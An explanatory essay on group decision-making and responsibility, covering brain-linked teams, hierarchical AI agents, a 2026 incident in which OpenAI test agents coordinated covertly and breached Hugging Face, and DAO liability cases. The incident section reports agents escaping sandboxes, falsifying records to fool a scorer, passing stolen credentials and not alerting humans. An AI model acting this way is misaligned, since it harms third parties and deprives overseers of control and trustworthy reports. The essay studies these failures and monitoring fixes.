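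Even a full log would not prove that Rosa had influenced the statement. Two members might make the same point, and a language model does not mark which paragraph each sentence came from. The operator could test her influence in seconds by drafting the statements several more times without her paragraph and comparing the results, much as the researchers did when they withheld criticisms from the software. If the drafts looked the same with and without her paragraph, and none mentioned the steps at the front door, she would have good grounds to demand another round before the group bought a padlock.

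## People whose brains are linked through a computer

The Habermas Machine works from paragraphs that people choose to write. A few research groups have instead had software read signals from team members' brains, either to pass one person's answer to another's brain or to decide how much each person's vote should count. They mostly use electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

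### Two Senders and a Receiver

In *BrainNet* (2019), Jiang, Stocco and colleagues describe what they believe was the first system to link more than two people's brains without surgery. Three people in separate rooms at the University of Washington played a simplified version of Tetris, a video game in which falling blocks must fit into gaps. Two of them, the Senders, could see the block and the gap. The third, the Receiver, could see only the block and had to decide whether to turn it upside down.

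1. Each Sender looks at one of two lights beside the screen. The "yes" light, for turning the block, flashes 17 times a second, and the "no" light flashes 15 times. The visual part of the brain responds in the same rhythm, so the software can tell from the EEG which light the Sender is watching. It moves a cursor towards "yes" or "no" accordingly.
2. The answers travel over the internet to a computer that controls a magnetic coil against the back of the Receiver's head. For a "yes", the coil gives a pulse strong enough to make the Receiver see a flash of light. For a "no", the pulse is too weak to see. The two Senders' pulses come eight seconds apart, and the screen shows whose answer each one carries.
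3. The Receiver decides whether to turn the block, and enters the decision by looking at a flashing light too.
4. The block drops halfway. The Senders see what the Receiver did and answer again, so the Receiver can correct a mistake.

Five groups played 16 blocks each and got 81.25% of them right on average, or 13 out of 16. Guessing would have given eight.

Each message carried one bit, a yes or a no. A letter of the alphabet takes nearly five bits, so at ten seconds per answer a Sender would need most of a minute to spell one. The researchers also measured how closely the Receiver's choices followed each Sender's, using mutual information:

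$$MI(R,S)=\sum_{r,s} p(r,s)\,\log_2\frac{p(r,s)}{p(r)\,p(s)}$$

Here $r$ and $s$ are the choices of the Receiver and a Sender, and $p$ is how often each choice or pair of choices occurs. The measure is 0 if their choices are unrelated and 1 if the Receiver always follows the Sender. It was 0.34 for one Sender in each group and 0.05 for the other.

The researchers had caused that difference by having the software pick one Sender in each group at random and send the wrong answer in 10 of the 16 trials, whatever that person had chosen. Everyone learned after each trial whether the block had fitted. As the session went on, the Receivers' choices followed the reliable Sender more closely, but did not follow the other Sender any more closely. Jiang and colleagues conclude that Receivers learned whom to trust. This is plausible, but they pooled all five groups because they had too few trials to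 follow each one separately, so the trend doesn't show that any particular Receiver learned.

The Receiver still made the decision. The coil produced a flash, which the Receiver had to interpret, compare with the other Sender's answer and then act on or ignore. In an earlier experiment, *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014), the receiving person had less to do. The signal went to the part of the brain that controls movement, so one person could trigger in another the movement a computer game required.

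### Votes weighted by brain signals

In a collaborative brain-computer interface, the members of a group all look at the same scene and press a button to answer a question about it. Software uses their brain signals to estimate how much to trust each answer, but it puts nothing into anybody's brain. Researchers at the University of Essex developed the method. *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making* (Poli, Valeriani and Cinel, 2014) describes their early version, in which people judged whether two patterns matched. In *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface* (Valeriani, Cinel and Poli, 2017), people saw an Arctic scene full of penguins for a quarter of a second and had to say whether it contained a polar bear.

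The software first learns how each person's EEG and response times differ between right and wrong answers. For every new answer, it then estimates the probability $w_p$ that person $p$ is right. If $d_p$ is +1 for "bear" and −1 for "no bear", the group's answer is

$$G=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_p w_p d_p\Big).$$

A member's weight therefore changes from picture to picture, which makes sense because even a sharp-eyed person sometimes blinks.

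Valeriani and colleagues tested ten people one at a time and afterwards combined their answers into every possible group. The brain-based weighting helped most in groups with an even number of members, where a simple majority vote can tie and the researchers broke ties at random. In groups of five, seven or nine, it did no better than a simple majority. In a second experiment with ten other people, it did better than a simple majority at every group size from two to nine. These people also stated how confident they were, and weighting votes by this stated confidence worked almost as well. The brain-based weights did better than the confidence-based ones at four group sizes and worse at two, with no clear difference at the other two.

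The group later tested harder scenes in *Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making* (Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues, 2021). People watched video of a dark corridor or an outpost at night and said whether a figure was wearing a helmet or a cap. Individuals were right 79.9% of the time in the corridor and 85.7% at the outpost. Groups of two to eight did significantly better when the software weighted their votes using brain signals, response times and stated confidence than when it took a simple majority. The software gives a group answer as soon as the fastest member has voted and updates it as the others respond, so somebody may act on the answer before a slower member has voted.

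A group can also include software as a member. In *Cyborg groups enhance face recognition in crowded environments*, Valeriani and Poli (2019) added a face-recognition program to the group. They report that such groups were up to 35% more accurate than unassisted groups of the same size, the average person or the program alone.

### When one member always wins

Suppose three people look for the polar bear. Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Cara are each right 60% of the time. Their errors are independent, and "bear" and "no bear" are equally likely.

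Under a simple majority vote, the group is right if all three are right, if Ana and one other are right, or if Ben and Cara are right and Ana is wrong:

$$0.324 + 0.432 + 0.036 = 0.792.$$

The group is right 79.2% of the time, which is worse than Ana alone.

Suppose Ana says "bear" and the other two say "no bear". The chance that Ana is right and both of them are wrong is $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$. The chance of the reverse is $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$. The odds are four to one in Ana's favour, so the group should follow her.

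Under these assumptions, the best general rule gives each person a weight of $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that the person is right. Ana's weight is about 2.20, and Ben's and Cara's are about 0.41 each. Ben and Cara's combined weight is only 0.81, so Ana's vote always decides the result and the group is right 90% of the time. The whole gain comes from Ben's and Cara's votes no longer affecting the result. It would take six people like Ben, all in agreement, to outvote Ana.

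The Essex formula gives less extra influence to the more accurate members because it uses the probabilities themselves as weights. Ben and Cara would have a combined weight of 1.2 against Ana's 0.9, so they could outvote her, and the group's accuracy would return to 79.2%. If every weight lies between 0.5 and 1, the formula can never overturn a two-to-one majority, which helps to explain why the researchers found their largest gains in groups that could tie.

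Weights that change with each picture can also give Ben and Cara some influence under the logarithmic rule. If Ana gets a poor look at a picture and has only a 65% chance of being right, her weight falls to 0.62 and the other two can outvote her.

### Drone operators and a misleading AI

Ben and Cara's errors are independent, but members who all see the same bad advice may make the same mistake. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, tested this with 17 people who watched virtual-reality footage from a drone and had to tell targets from other objects. An AI marked each object in red or blue to show its own opinion. The participants knew that it could be wrong. The researchers then simulated teams of eight from the individual answers. These are the results in dim light:

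| How the team decides | Accuracy on all trials | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 89.4% | 42.6% |
| Votes weighted by stated confidence | 91.1% | 54.4% |
| Brain signals only | 91.4% | 68.3% |
| Brain signals and stated confidence | 93.3% | 63.2% |
| Best single member | 91.0% | 82.6% |

When the AI was wrong, a majority vote was less accurate than chance, but using brain signals recovered much of the lost accuracy. A possible explanation is that, in averaged recordings, the visual response still distinguished targets from other objects even when people pressed the wrong button. The brain-only team still got almost a third of the trials with wrong AI advice wrong. Following the member who best resisted the AI would have worked better, but that would have required knowing in advance who that was.

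A newer study by some of the same researchers is less encouraging. *Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict from the brain activity of 23 people whether each answer would be right, before they pressed the button. The predictions were correct 61.4% of the time in dim light, which the researchers compare with a chance level of 50%. But the participants were right 77.6% of the time, so always predicting "right" would have been correct about 78% of the time. The software predicted "wrong" for only 46% of the wrong answers, and for 35% of the right ones.

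Even such a weak warning can help when many people's signals are combined. In simulated teams of 16 whose votes were tied or nearly tied, the weighting picked the right side 88.2% of the time. In bright light, where people made few mistakes for the software to learn from, the same method's accuracy fell towards 10%. Useless weights would have scored near 50%, so the method was systematically picking the wrong side.

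Weighting votes by stated confidence did better than weighting them by brain signals, at 99.4% for teams of 16 in dim light. Baker and colleagues answer that people can state their confidence only after they decide, while the brain signal is available earlier. But the software can't weight a vote until the member has cast it, so in these simulations the signal would save only the time it takes to ask members how confident they are. The signal might also be used to warn a member before she pressed the button, but the study did not test this.

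Combining signals from more brains does not always improve detection. Fincham, Betts and Anderson (2026), in *Combining EEG signals from the 2 members of a team*, recorded EEG from 21 pairs of people playing a video game. Both players' signals together were best for detecting when the pair had destroyed an enemy fortress, but when a player died in the game, that player's signal alone was best for detecting it.

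### Keeping a signal back

A BrainNet Sender could not abstain, because if the cursor had reached neither side when time ran out, the software recorded whichever answer was nearer. The Receiver could not avoid seeing a flash, though they could ignore it. When most of the evidence on linked brains still came from rats, Trimper, Wolpe and Rommelfanger (2014) warned in *When “I” becomes “We”* that a receiving brain would presumably be unable to refuse a signal, and that somebody might one day use such links to coerce people.

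Responding to BrainNet, Hildt (2019) argues in *Multi-Person Brain-To-Brain Interfaces* that consent requires senders to control which signals the system records and passes on, and receivers to control what they get, from whom and when. In a large network, receivers might block people as they do on social media. To protect senders, she suggests restricting a system to very specific signals, as BrainNet did. This limits what other members learn, but the operator may collect much more. For example, Bhattacharyya and colleagues also recorded heart rate, breathing, skin conductance and pupil size, though they used only EEG, response times and stated confidence in this analysis.

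In weighted voting, a member chooses which button to press, but the software estimates her confidence from her brain activity. It may therefore detect doubts that she could have kept to herself if a form had asked how sure she was. The volunteers in these experiments had signed consent forms, but a soldier or employee whose superior tells her to wear the cap would find it harder to refuse. Trimper and colleagues expected the military to be among the first users, and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the 2026 drone study. A civilian employer in the EU would also have to determine whether doubt counts as an emotion, because the AI Act bans most software that infers workers' emotions.

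### Knowing one's weight

Participants in the Essex experiments could not have known their weight in a group decision, because the researchers mostly formed the groups afterwards. In a working team, Ben would have good reason to ask how much his vote counts. He may believe that he shares in each decision even if his vote can never change one. The weight of his vote also affects how much responsibility he bears for the result.

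Designers have some reason not to show Ben his weights during the task. In a third experiment, Valeriani and colleagues let pairs see each other's answer and stated confidence after each picture, and then answer again. Their first answers were wrong 33.7% of the time, compared with 18.5% and 22.6% for people who worked alone in the earlier experiments. Their second answers were no better, and their stated confidence was no longer a reliable guide to who was right. There were only seven pairs, and they were not the people from the earlier experiments, so part of the gap may not be due to communication. Even if communication caused the extra errors, the operator could show Ben his weights at the end of a session.

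He would also need to know how the software arrived at them. BrainNet's Receivers came to rely less on a Sender whose answers the software had falsified, and Jiang and colleagues do not report whether the Senders knew about this. If that Sender's messages were right in only 6 of 16 trials, the logarithmic rule would assign a weight of −0.51 and count each "yes" as evidence for "no". A record of only the delivered messages would make the Sender look incompetent, so to clear the Sender it must also show what the Sender chose.

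### Whose decision it is

Trimper and colleagues imagine a soldier on patrol with a camera on his helmet. A second soldier watches the video and can send a warning directly to the first soldier's brain. They ask which of the two is responsible if the first soldier then shoots a civilian. The second soldier may have sent a false warning on purpose, or the software may have misread the signal.

The soldier's responsibility depends partly on what the signal does. If he sees a flash, as BrainNet's Receivers did, he still chooses to fire, much as he might after hearing "threat" on the radio. He may deserve blame for shooting on so little information. If the signal makes his finger move, he has not chosen to fire, and Thompson's standard would excuse him because he acted under compulsion.

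A weighted vote can also produce a decision that no member supported. Suppose all eight drone operators press "no target" and the software announces a target because of their brain signals. None of them could explain that answer to an inquiry. Baker and colleagues suggest using the signals as a channel for "implicit dissent", which could prompt a team to think again or trigger a safety lock. A prompt is easier to defend than an override, because the operators can look again and then give reasons for what they decide.

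Hildt doubts that people in large brain networks could make autonomous decisions at all, since they would often not know where a signal came from. BrainNet's Receivers did know, because the screen labelled each pulse. Her objection therefore applies more strongly to a large, anonymous network than to the system Jiang and colleagues built.

### Merged minds

Experiments on animals have gone further than those on people. In *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet* (2015), Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues combined brain activity from two or three monkeys to move one virtual arm. In one arrangement, one monkey controlled the arm's horizontal position and another its vertical position. With long training, the monkeys' brain activity became more closely correlated. Sharing control of an arm is still very different from sharing thoughts.

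In *When Two Become One*, the philosophers Zohny and Savulescu (2024) use imaginary cases that range from loosely connected pairs to fully merged minds, and discuss the loss of identity and the domination of one person by another. *Merging Minds* asks whether ideas such as autonomy and responsibility, which people now extend from individuals to groups, would still apply to "Collective Minds". It is reasonable to ask these questions early, though no experiment described here has produced a merged mind.

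*Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, a review of military technology, treats the problem as more imminent. It argues that brain-to-brain links blur individual responsibility and that a model of collective responsibility may suit them better. It cites BrainNet as the first such link and says that it can connect up to five people. However, Rao and colleagues had linked two people years earlier, and BrainNet linked three people at a time, in five separate groups. Within a group, the two Senders gave at most four yes-or-no answers per block, and the Receiver knew who had sent each one. With a proper log, an inquiry could divide responsibility among them much as it would if they had spoken by telephone.

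## A large group of AI agents that acted together

An inquiry could divide responsibility among the three people in a BrainNet game because each sent only a few labelled answers. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents broke into another company's computers. Nobody had designed this group, whereas companies that deliberately build groups of agents usually put one agent in charge.

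### Orchestrators and workers

The agent in charge, called an orchestrator, receives a goal from a person, splits it into parts, gives each part to a worker agent and merges the results. Suppose a small firm asks whether it can move to a new office by June. The orchestrator has one worker look up rents, a second read the firm's current lease and a third get quotes from removal companies, then turns their answers into a one-page recommendation. OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an official tool of this kind, which a model can use to start a few "subagents", give them tasks and exchange information with them.

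An orchestrator can easily keep track of three workers, but keeping track of 50 is much harder. If all 50 talk to one another instead, they form 1,225 pairs. *Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI* (Ji, Hyun and Chen, 2026) borrows a solution from human organisations by adding layers of management. Its system, ORCH, arranges the agents in a tree, with workers at the bottom and two kinds of manager above them.

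- A horizontal manager handles work that can go on in parallel, such as sending five drones to search five parts of a forest.
- A vertical manager handles work that has to happen in order. It splits a mission into phases $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots, \phi_K$ and assigns tasks only for the current one. When that phase is complete, it starts the next.

To put out a fire, a vertical manager might plan three phases: find the fire, fly firefighters to it and extinguish it. It can give the work in each phase to a horizontal manager. With 50 workers in five groups of ten, the top manager deals with five managers instead of 50 workers.

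Ji and colleagues tested ORCH on 25 simulated wildfire missions with up to 50 firefighters, bulldozers, drones and helicopters. In some missions a helicopter failed or a second fire broke out. Human-designed hierarchies scored 64% higher on average than four earlier systems and were 74% more efficient. When a language model designed the hierarchy and a second model criticised its drafts, the gains were 44% and 53%. Larger language models did not always do better, so the structure mattered as well as each agent's ability.

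The researchers chose the missions partly to test organisation, which may favour a system built around it. The four systems compared with ORCH also presumably differed from it in more than their structure, so the gains do not measure the effect of hierarchy alone. Because every worker in a tree has one manager, an investigator can follow an order up to whoever first gave it, an advantage that the scores do not measure.

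### A test that some agents could not pass

In early July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and was told to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives the fullest outside account of what followed in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

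OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. It ran them without some of its usual safeguards to find out the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack used a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The others used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

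Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not lead to the flag. Neither OpenAI nor the test's builders intended this. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

The agents all had access to one internal store of software packages. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders there and that other agents could see the folder names. It used one to ask for help, and others replied in the same way. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised board.

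The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring software would check their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Hundreds of them spent days looking for a way to fool this check. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

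The attack grew out of that search. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, and the agents looked there for clues about the scorer. By then they had found ways onto the internet. On 10 July, one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed and posted them on the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to extract files from the company's servers. Within a day, agents had administrator-level access to parts of the company's systems, and they eventually copied four private code repositories. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

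### Who gave the orders

No person told the agents to form a group, and no single agent controlled it. The agent closest to an orchestrator called itself PHASEONE, plus a suffix that OpenAI withheld. It arrived about ten hours after the board began, with a large computing budget. The agent that had started the board had the same task and passed its notes to PHASEONE. PHASEONE then organised three lines of work: replacing the target programs with easier ones, falsifying the agents' records, and tampering with the grading.

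PHASEONE sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE. But PHASEONE sent only about 20% of all assignments at the start, and about 5% by 11 July. Other agents, including one called JAN183411, handed out most of the jobs in the attack on Hugging Face. They became coordinators simply by posting instructions that others followed.

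Orders also only partly explain why agents joined. METR had AI software classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. The software found that 97 were motivated by an interest in the scorer, but only 25 by a direct assignment or an agreed division of labour. According to METR, agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help with their own tasks. They hoped to find something interesting to share on the board, and they were generally inclined to help other agents.

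The agents developed rules for sharing work. An agent could claim a file as its "owner", post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or post VETO to block a plan. Once, the owner of a shared file went silent and the file disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then uploaded its own copy. Another agent proposed something riskier and allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, though at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

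### Whether any agent objected

The coordinators had no wages or shifts to withhold, so members could refuse with little consequence. They relied on persuasion, even for experiments that would probably ruin a volunteer's own task. Recruiters looked for agents that had little computing budget left or whose records already showed they had seen the flag. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, and the first appears to have given in.

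Very few agents refused to join the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, over 90% took part. METR found one agent that stayed out because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to shut down Hugging Face's machines. When an agent suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to private data, another vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. The veto carried the same name as the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials.

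In the reasoning they wrote out before acting, many of the agents said that the attack was outside their task. One went ahead anyway and gave the reason "task impossible, peers doing it." METR searched the records and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. One wrote that reporting was not its task, and another that there was no user to notify. The agents had no obvious way to reach a person, and they did not look for one.

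### What OpenAI knew, and what it changed

OpenAI's own chronology contains several warnings.

- In May, agents in training used the same software store to leave each other notes, and an internal team noticed.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using the store as a message board during an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 4 July, heavy use by agents put the store out of action. Staff then discovered that somebody had gained administrator access to it, and OpenAI later traced this to the agents.
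- On 7 July, after rebuilding the store and blocking the flaw the agents had used, OpenAI resumed the tests. The agents had a new message board the next day.

OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood how important the board was. It did not notice the activity that led it to discover the attack until 19 July, six days after the attack ended. It also accepts that its training had rewarded models for getting round restrictions and had reinforced their use of improvised channels.

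Nevertheless, the company describes the incident as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination looks less rare in the company's chronology, where the first request on the message board in May also came from an agent whose task depended on a file it could not reach.

OpenAI has since shut down the research model and its close relatives, removed the software store from the research environment and tightened its network controls. It is extending the software that monitors its models' reasoning and actions so that it also covers training and tests, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work. Under that rule, the staff on call on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the run continue.

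According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had time to catch them, since the board was active for over two days before the first files came out. But OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what to look for, and the next group of agents may behave differently.

### What outsiders could establish

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had the contents of the main message board and the records of about 1,300 agents, which let them trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it and reconstruct how the projects developed.

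The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how good the safeguards were and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR therefore made no finding on whether OpenAI should have resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment. It acknowledges being conscious that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but stands by its findings.

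The records had weaknesses too. At least 96 of them contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. The agents seem to have been trying to fool the automatic scorer, and METR found little sign that they wanted to deceive people. The records were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was describing, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. The figures for messages and participants are therefore more reliable than those for motives.

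The Decoder reports that the fuller inquiry METR has outlined would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies dealt with the cause, and that this could take weeks or months.

### Senators and a lawsuit

METR could ask OpenAI questions but could not impose consequences, so it was not a forum in Bovens's sense. Public authorities have more power. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the break-in before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

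In September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions, and called it reckless to continue testing after it had detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Senators from both parties also made separate requests for information (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

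California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he wants the court to require monitoring and secure test environments, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation, the penalty would be $1.75 million. An order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company. OpenAI had not commented on the suit when Engadget published its report.

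The complaint also alleges at least 80 other incidents, according to Grande's *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (2026). SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which relays NBC News, reports that the state claims OpenAI admitted these to investigators but made only 27 public. If that is true, it further weakens the description of the July attack as an outlier. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* notes that a few days before California sued, the campaign group Public Citizen and other non-profits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further AI development.

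Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI can answer that it had fixed the flaw it knew about and that the agents then found one nobody had known about. Matthias might see a responsibility gap, since nobody could have predicted the agents' route. But on Thompson's standard the company needed to foresee only the kind of harm. By 5 July it knew that somebody had taken over the software store during its tests, and its staff had already linked suspicious activity there to agents. It had good reason to expect another attempt, though perhaps not one involving 700 agents and another company.

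### Tracing a failure to one step

Investigators need to know which agent went wrong, and researchers have tried to identify it automatically. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset built from the failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. People labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive mistake.

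Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the same run with agent $i$'s action at step $t$ corrected. The action is a candidate if

$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0.$$

When correcting any one of several mistakes would have prevented the failure, the earliest counts as the decisive mistake. In the office example, suppose the worker reading the lease mistakes six months' notice for six weeks, and the orchestrator recommends the move without checking. Correcting either action would have saved the firm from paying two rents. Under this definition, the worker's mistake is decisive because it came first, although the firm might reasonably blame the orchestrator more for failing to check.

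Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to use the logs to find the mistakes. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent that made the mistake and 14.2% for naming the step where it happened, and some methods did worse than guessing. Newer models should do better, but METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that very long logs are still difficult for them.

Better models would not solve the problem in the July case, because there may be no decisive step to find. If the agent that started the main board had never posted, the others could have used another board that had been running for about five hours. If PHASEONE had assigned nothing, other coordinators could have done so. One could therefore excuse each agent by saying that the attack would have happened without it, but Thompson rejects that excuse when people make it. The clearest candidates for a decisive step were human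 decisions, such as letting the run continue in June and resuming the tests in July, and a search of the agents' logs would not find those decisions.

### Keeping responsibility clear when agents delegate

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that whoever delegates a task, whether a person or an agent, should settle in advance who has authority over it, what its limits are and who answers for the result. An agent that passes on part of its task should grant only the permissions that part needs, check the work that comes back and vouch for it to whoever assigned the task. At certain points in a long chain of delegation, an agent should have to either accept responsibility for everything further down or stop and ask a person.

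Narrower permissions would have helped in July. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for the software store, and the agents later passed stolen credentials around. If each credential had worked only for one agent and one task, other agents could not have used it after it was posted on the board. OpenAI could have arranged this for its own systems, but not for the passwords that Hugging Face's users had left on the internet.

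Vouching for subordinates would have achieved less, because nobody had delegated the attack. OpenAI gave each agent a separate test, and the orders on the board originated with agents that had no authority to give them. The agents' own signatures could show that a message came from a particular agent, but not that anyone had put that agent in charge. Under the proposal, an agent could have rejected PHASEONE's orders because they did not trace back to a person.

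Very few of the agents considered alerting a human, and they had no obvious way to do so. OpenAI could provide one and require approval only when an agent wants to reach a system outside its test. Such requests should be rare enough for a person to examine each one properly. OpenAI would have to enforce this rule through the network, because it could not rely on agents that had already broken out of their sandboxes to follow it.

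## Organisations run by code and votes, and whom the courts held liable

California could sue OpenAI over the July attack because OpenAI is a company, with directors, an address and a bank account. Some groups do business without forming a company. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), members vote on what the group should do with tokens, which are digital units that people can buy and sell. A program counts the votes and carries out the result. It runs on a blockchain, a shared public record that many computers keep.

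In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), the program is the coordinator, and it usually counts one vote per token. The members are supposed to be the operator, since they set the goals together. When a DAO causes a loss, its founders and investors often argue that no one was in charge. US judges have mostly been unconvinced, but they have not settled which members must pay.

### From a proposal to an action

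Suppose a DAO runs a lending service and has issued a million tokens. Priya holds 10,000 of them, or 1%. One of the founders, Max, wants to launch a new version of the lending program without waiting for a $200,000 security audit. The details differ between DAOs, but his proposal might go through these steps:

1. Max describes the idea on the DAO's online forum, and holders argue about it.
2. He submits the proposal to the blockchain, along with the exact instruction for the program to carry out if it passes.
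3. Voting stays open for five days. Holders cast 60,000 votes for the proposal and 30,000 against, including Priya's 10,000. The rules require a majority and a turnout of at least 40,000, so it passes.
4. The program waits two days, which gives holders time to sell their tokens or point out a mistake.
5. Anyone can then trigger the instruction, and the new version replaces the old one. No manager has to sign anything.

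Holders of 6% of the tokens have decided for everybody. Priya could have stopped the launch by finding another 30,000 votes against it. Some DAOs let a small committee cancel a proposal during the two-day wait. After the program has acted, there may be nobody who can reverse it.

### A stolen key and a partnership nobody signed

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded bZx, a service for lending cryptocurrency and trading with borrowed money, and at first ran it through a company. In August 2021 the company transferred its assets to the bZx DAO and dissolved. Kistner had said on a public call that if regulators asked them to comply, they wouldn't really be able to do anything, because "we've given it all to the community".

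That November, a developer opened a Word document attached to a fraudulent email, which let a thief steal the developer's private key, a kind of password. That key alone was enough to empty the service on two of the three blockchains it used, regardless of what the holders had voted for. Users lost about $55 million.

The DAO approved a compensation plan that paid victims partly in the DAO's own tokens and partly in "debt tokens" that it would buy back gradually. The victims alleged that full repayment would take thousands of years. Nineteen of them, who had lost $1.7 million in total, sued for negligence. They pointed out that thieves had already taken about $9 million from bZx in three attacks in 2020.

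The DAO was not a registered company, so the victims argued that it was a general partnership. *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, sets out the rule. In California, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, even if they don't intend to, unless they set up a formal entity such as a company. Each partner is jointly and severally liable for the partnership's debts, so a creditor can demand the whole amount from any one of them.

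The defendants replied that token holders controlled only a few settings and had never agreed to share losses. They argued that making every holder a partner would be a "radical expansion" of the law. Judge Larry Burns was not persuaded. The victims alleged that holders could vote to hire people, change the organisation's goals and share out the treasury among themselves, much as a company pays dividends. The founders could also have registered an entity with limited liability, but chose not to.

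In March 2023 the judge let the case continue against Kistner and two investment firms, which say they never held the tokens. He dismissed the claim against Bean, who had too little connection with California. He also dismissed the claim against Leveragebox, which allegedly operated the trading product when the theft happened, because nobody had alleged that it held tokens, voted or shared in the profits. An investor could therefore owe millions as a partner while the company that allegedly ran the product owed nothing. The victims might have had a better claim against Leveragebox for its own carelessness, but they had sued everyone as partners.

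The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Burns decided that the victims had described a careless partnership. He did not find that the partnership had existed or that it had been careless, and he did not order anyone to pay.

### The defendant that never appeared

Many bZx holders exchanged their tokens for those of a successor, the Ooki DAO. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and related trading in the United States, sued the Ooki DAO for running an illegal trading platform. The complaint was about trading outside the rules that protect customers and did not depend on a theft.

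Nobody came to court to defend the DAO, but outside groups filed briefs in a dispute over whether the CFTC had properly notified it of the lawsuit. According to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*, the court accepted the notice because the agency had plausibly described the DAO as an unincorporated association. A group can be an unincorporated association without registering.

The partnership rule may explain why nobody appeared for the DAO. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the investment firm Grayscale, said in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* that anyone who did would have identified themselves as a member, and so might have been personally liable for what the DAO did. Each holder therefore had a reason to leave the defence to somebody else.

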